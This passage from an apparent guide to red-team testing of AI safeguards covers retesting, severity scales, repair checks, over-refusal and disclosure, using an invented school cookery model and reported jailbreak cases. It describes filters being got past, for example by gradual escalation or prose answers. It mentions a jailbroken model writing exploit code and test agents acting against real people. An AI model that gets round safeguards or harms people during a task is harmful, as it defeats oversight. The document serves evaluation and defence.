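Suppose the school wants to replace its model with a retrained version. Attacks on the new version succeed 40 times in 500, compared with 20 in 500 for the current version. The top of the confidence interval is 10.7%, and the success rate has risen by 4 percentage points. Both figures exceed their limits, so the school keeps the old version while the tester investigates.

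The tester first repeats the whole test, not just the 40 successful attacks, since some of those probably worked by luck. The second run gives 38 successes, so the result holds up.

People then read the flagged replies from both versions, along with a sample of the others, without knowing which version wrote them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows why this matters. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate had more than doubled. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content, and its rules allow such translation.

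The score for extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925 in the same test. OpenAI says that the declines in most categories are not statistically significant, but its table doesn't give the number of prompts. A score of 0.925 could mean three failures in 40 prompts or 30 in 400. If GPT-5.4 had faced the same number of prompts, chance could easily explain the drop with 40 prompts (a p-value of 0.24), but almost certainly not with 400.

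The tester at the school compares the settings of the two versions and finds that the new one allows longer replies. Restoring the old limit hardly changes the number of successful attacks, so the longer limit doesn't explain the increase. Most of the increase came from gradual escalation, which succeeded 22 times in 100 on the new version and 5 times in 100 on the old one. The other four classes of attack together rose only from 15 to 18 successes in 400.

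To find the component responsible, the tester runs both versions with the output filter on and off, using a private copy of the product.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 of 500 (12.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| New model | 62 of 500 (12.4%) | 40 of 500 (8.0%) |

Attacks succeed against the new model itself about as often as against the old one. The filter stopped two thirds of the successful attacks on the old model but only about a third of those on the new one, perhaps because the new model describes the sauce in prose and the filter learned to spot lists of ingredients. Retraining the model would probably have wasted money.

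### Holding, restricting or withdrawing

If the new version isn't out yet, the easiest response is to keep the old one. Once the new version is in use, the company may have to restrict the affected function, limit who can use it, or withdraw the version.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

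Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported two weeks later that the severity was still contested, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

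Anthropic's best evidence came from giving the same tasks to weaker models, a comparison that other testers could copy. Several of these models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The jailbreak had therefore given the researchers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The comparison can't show what the same method might have extracted with harder targets.

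An agreed severity scale would at least have given both sides the same criteria. Anthropic published a draft of one after the dispute. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the last. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which guards against a company explaining away a bad result.

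A company can decide in advance how it will respond to each severity level. For the most severe level, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Checking the fix

The quickest way to fix a reported jailbreak is to block the messages in the report, but close variants may still work. A broader block may stop the variants but also many legitimate requests. The invented figures below compare three repairs to the school's filter.

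| Test of the new version | No fix | Block the reported messages | Make the filter stricter | Retrain the filter on the new model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original escalation attacks that succeed, of 100 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unseen variants that succeed, of 100 | 21 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Ordinary cookery questions answered, of 200 | 197 | 197 | 193 | 196 |
| Harmless questions about similar sauces answered, of 100 | 95 | 94 | 52 | 91 |

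Blocking the reported messages looks like the best repair if the tester reruns only the original attacks. The stricter filter refuses nearly half of the harmless questions that resemble attempts to get the recipe. Testing it on ordinary questions doesn't reveal this problem, because most of them have nothing to do with sauces. A test of over-refusal therefore needs harmless requests that are close to the forbidden ones.

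The tester should write the variants before the repair and try them on the unrepaired system, because a variant that fails there can't show that the repair worked. The tester can share half of the variants with the people building the repair but must keep the rest hidden from them until the retest.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. That figure corresponds to the first row of the table, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops variants. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but its post gives no success rate from those tests.

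The new classifier used in the fix also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some over-blocking was already deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may get only requests within this margin past the filter, so the tester has to specify whether getting past the filter counts as success or whether the reply must also be harmful.

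A later update shows how large the over-blocking could be in biology. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these fallbacks for biology by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms are among those that should now get through more often. A percentage fall needs a starting rate beside it, because a drop from 10% of biology questions to 1.5% and a drop from 1% to 0.15% are both 85% falls. Switching off the filter would cut fallbacks by 100%, so the figure also needs a result for harmful requests under the same settings.

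A change in the rules can make a filter look more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. To separate the rule change from improvement in the filter, a tester could report the error rate for requests that both the old and the new rules allow. A rule change can also distort the attack test, because a judge that still applies the old rules might count a newly permitted answer as a successful jailbreak.

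When the school's retrained filter passes, the tester runs the full test again and gets 22 successes in 500. The successful conversations and the working variants go into the regression suite, each with its success rate before the repair. The case closes once the released product passes the suite, since the product's settings may differ from the test copy's.

### An unconfirmed fix

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, and it also worked in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked before the model went on sale.

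OpenAI also reports that its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. This is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the repair stopped the one AISI found. The correct status for AISI's jailbreak would be "repaired, not independently confirmed".

A short check at the start of a retest can catch this kind of problem. The tester sends a few requests with known results, including some harmless ones that should get an answer and one that the old safeguards allowed but the new ones should block. If any result is wrong, the tester stops and asks for the right version. Without this check, the tester might not notice that an attack succeeded because somebody left an old filter in place, or failed because the service was refusing everything.

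The release rule should also cover a retest that can't be completed for technical reasons, because a company under pressure will be tempted to treat "couldn't test" as "passed". For a universal jailbreak in a dangerous domain, it seems better to delay the release or restrict the affected function until the retest works. Even a successful retest would cover only the known jailbreak, and AISI went on to find new ones in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

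### What to publish

A published result should let readers work out what the tester measured and whether the result can be compared with the previous one. This is an invented example of the school's record after the repair.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model 5.2, system prompt 12, output filter 3.1, replies up to 800 words, all safeguards on |
| Dates | Tested 3 to 7 October, released 12 October |
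| Tester and access | The school's own tester, who could see the filter's decisions. No outside check. |
| Attack budget | One attempt on each of 500 requests. Separate results for ten attempts and for conversations. |
| Edition | Edition 2, with 250 anchor items and 250 renewed ones |
| Judge | Version 1.4. People read every flagged reply and 150 others. |
| Result | 22 of 500 (4.4%, interval 2.9% to 6.6%) |
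| Reference version | 20 of 500 (4.0%, interval 2.6% to 6.1%) |
| Change | +0.4 points (interval −2.1 to +2.9), so a rise of 2 points is still possible |
| Harmless requests | 196 of 200 ordinary questions answered, and 91 of 100 about similar sauces |
| Breaks in the series | Edition 2 replaced edition 1 in January. Bridge run attached. |
| Cases | Escalation weakness found in September, repaired, and retested with unseen variants |
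| Withheld | The wording of the attacks. The model's developer has it. |

Breaks in the series are easy to leave out of the record. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark, which was based on StrongREJECT, with a harder test that uses whole conversations, so a chart of OpenAI's jailbreak scores needs a break at that point. OpenAI also compares each new model with the latest versions of its older models, and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. A reader who copied one score from each launch document would unknowingly compare different versions of the models.

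### Why developers' figures don't line up

The figures in VentureBeat's comparison of spring 2026 show how far apart the developers' tests for prompt injection are.

| Developer | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Share of adaptive attacks that hijacked a browser agent, over 129 environments with ten tries each |
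| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | Robustness to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Higher is better. |
| Meta | 17.6% without defences, 1.75% with them | Success of attacks from AgentDojo, as a test of Meta's separate guardrail software |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | Google says that resistance has increased |

Even converted to a 3.7% failure rate, OpenAI's 0.963 isn't comparable to Anthropic's 31.5%, because only Anthropic's attackers could adapt to the model. The blogger thezvi also complains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what it measures. The figure is more useful for comparing OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998, so if the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present this as a regression.

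Anthropic's figures vary by product and settings, so a buyer has to find the one that matches what it will use. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products with all their safeguards, which a company building on the model through Anthropic's programming interface doesn't get. With extended thinking turned off, no attack got past the safeguards in any of the 129 environments. On coding tasks, the rate with safeguards was 2.09%.

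Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the coding test. Publishing results like these is commercially risky, because a developer that tests harder and reports more will have the worst-looking numbers. Shared tests run by outsiders, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, would reduce that risk.

### Disclosure and independence

Publishing the full attacks would let other researchers check a result, but it would also give attackers a working method. If the attacks are only reported privately, the developer can leave the weakness unfixed, and other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it.

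A tester can preserve most of the scientific value by publishing the class of attack, the success rate and the budget, and giving the wording only to the affected developers and government institutes. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later sees the file can then confirm it is the one the tester used. Publishing the wording more widely is safest after developers have fixed the weakness, although they can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

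The terms of reporting programmes affect how much of this is possible. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme doesn't pay for reports and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

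A developer's own testers can switch components on and off, read the logs and retest a repair the same day, but they work for the company that wants to launch the model. Outsiders don't have that conflict, but they depend on the developer for access. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI supplied both the malicious requests and the faulty version. Outsiders may also have interests of their own, as Amazon does in AI and Cisco does in security products.

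Evaluators can also lose access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI had also paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests took action against real people. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October.

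A sensible division is for the developer to run the routine tests and for outsiders to confirm that serious jailbreaks have been fixed and repeat a sample of the full test each year. The outsiders should choose some of the requests themselves. Their contract should let them publish the result without the developer's approval, including a result of "access refused". It should let the developer ask them to withhold details only if those details would help an attacker.
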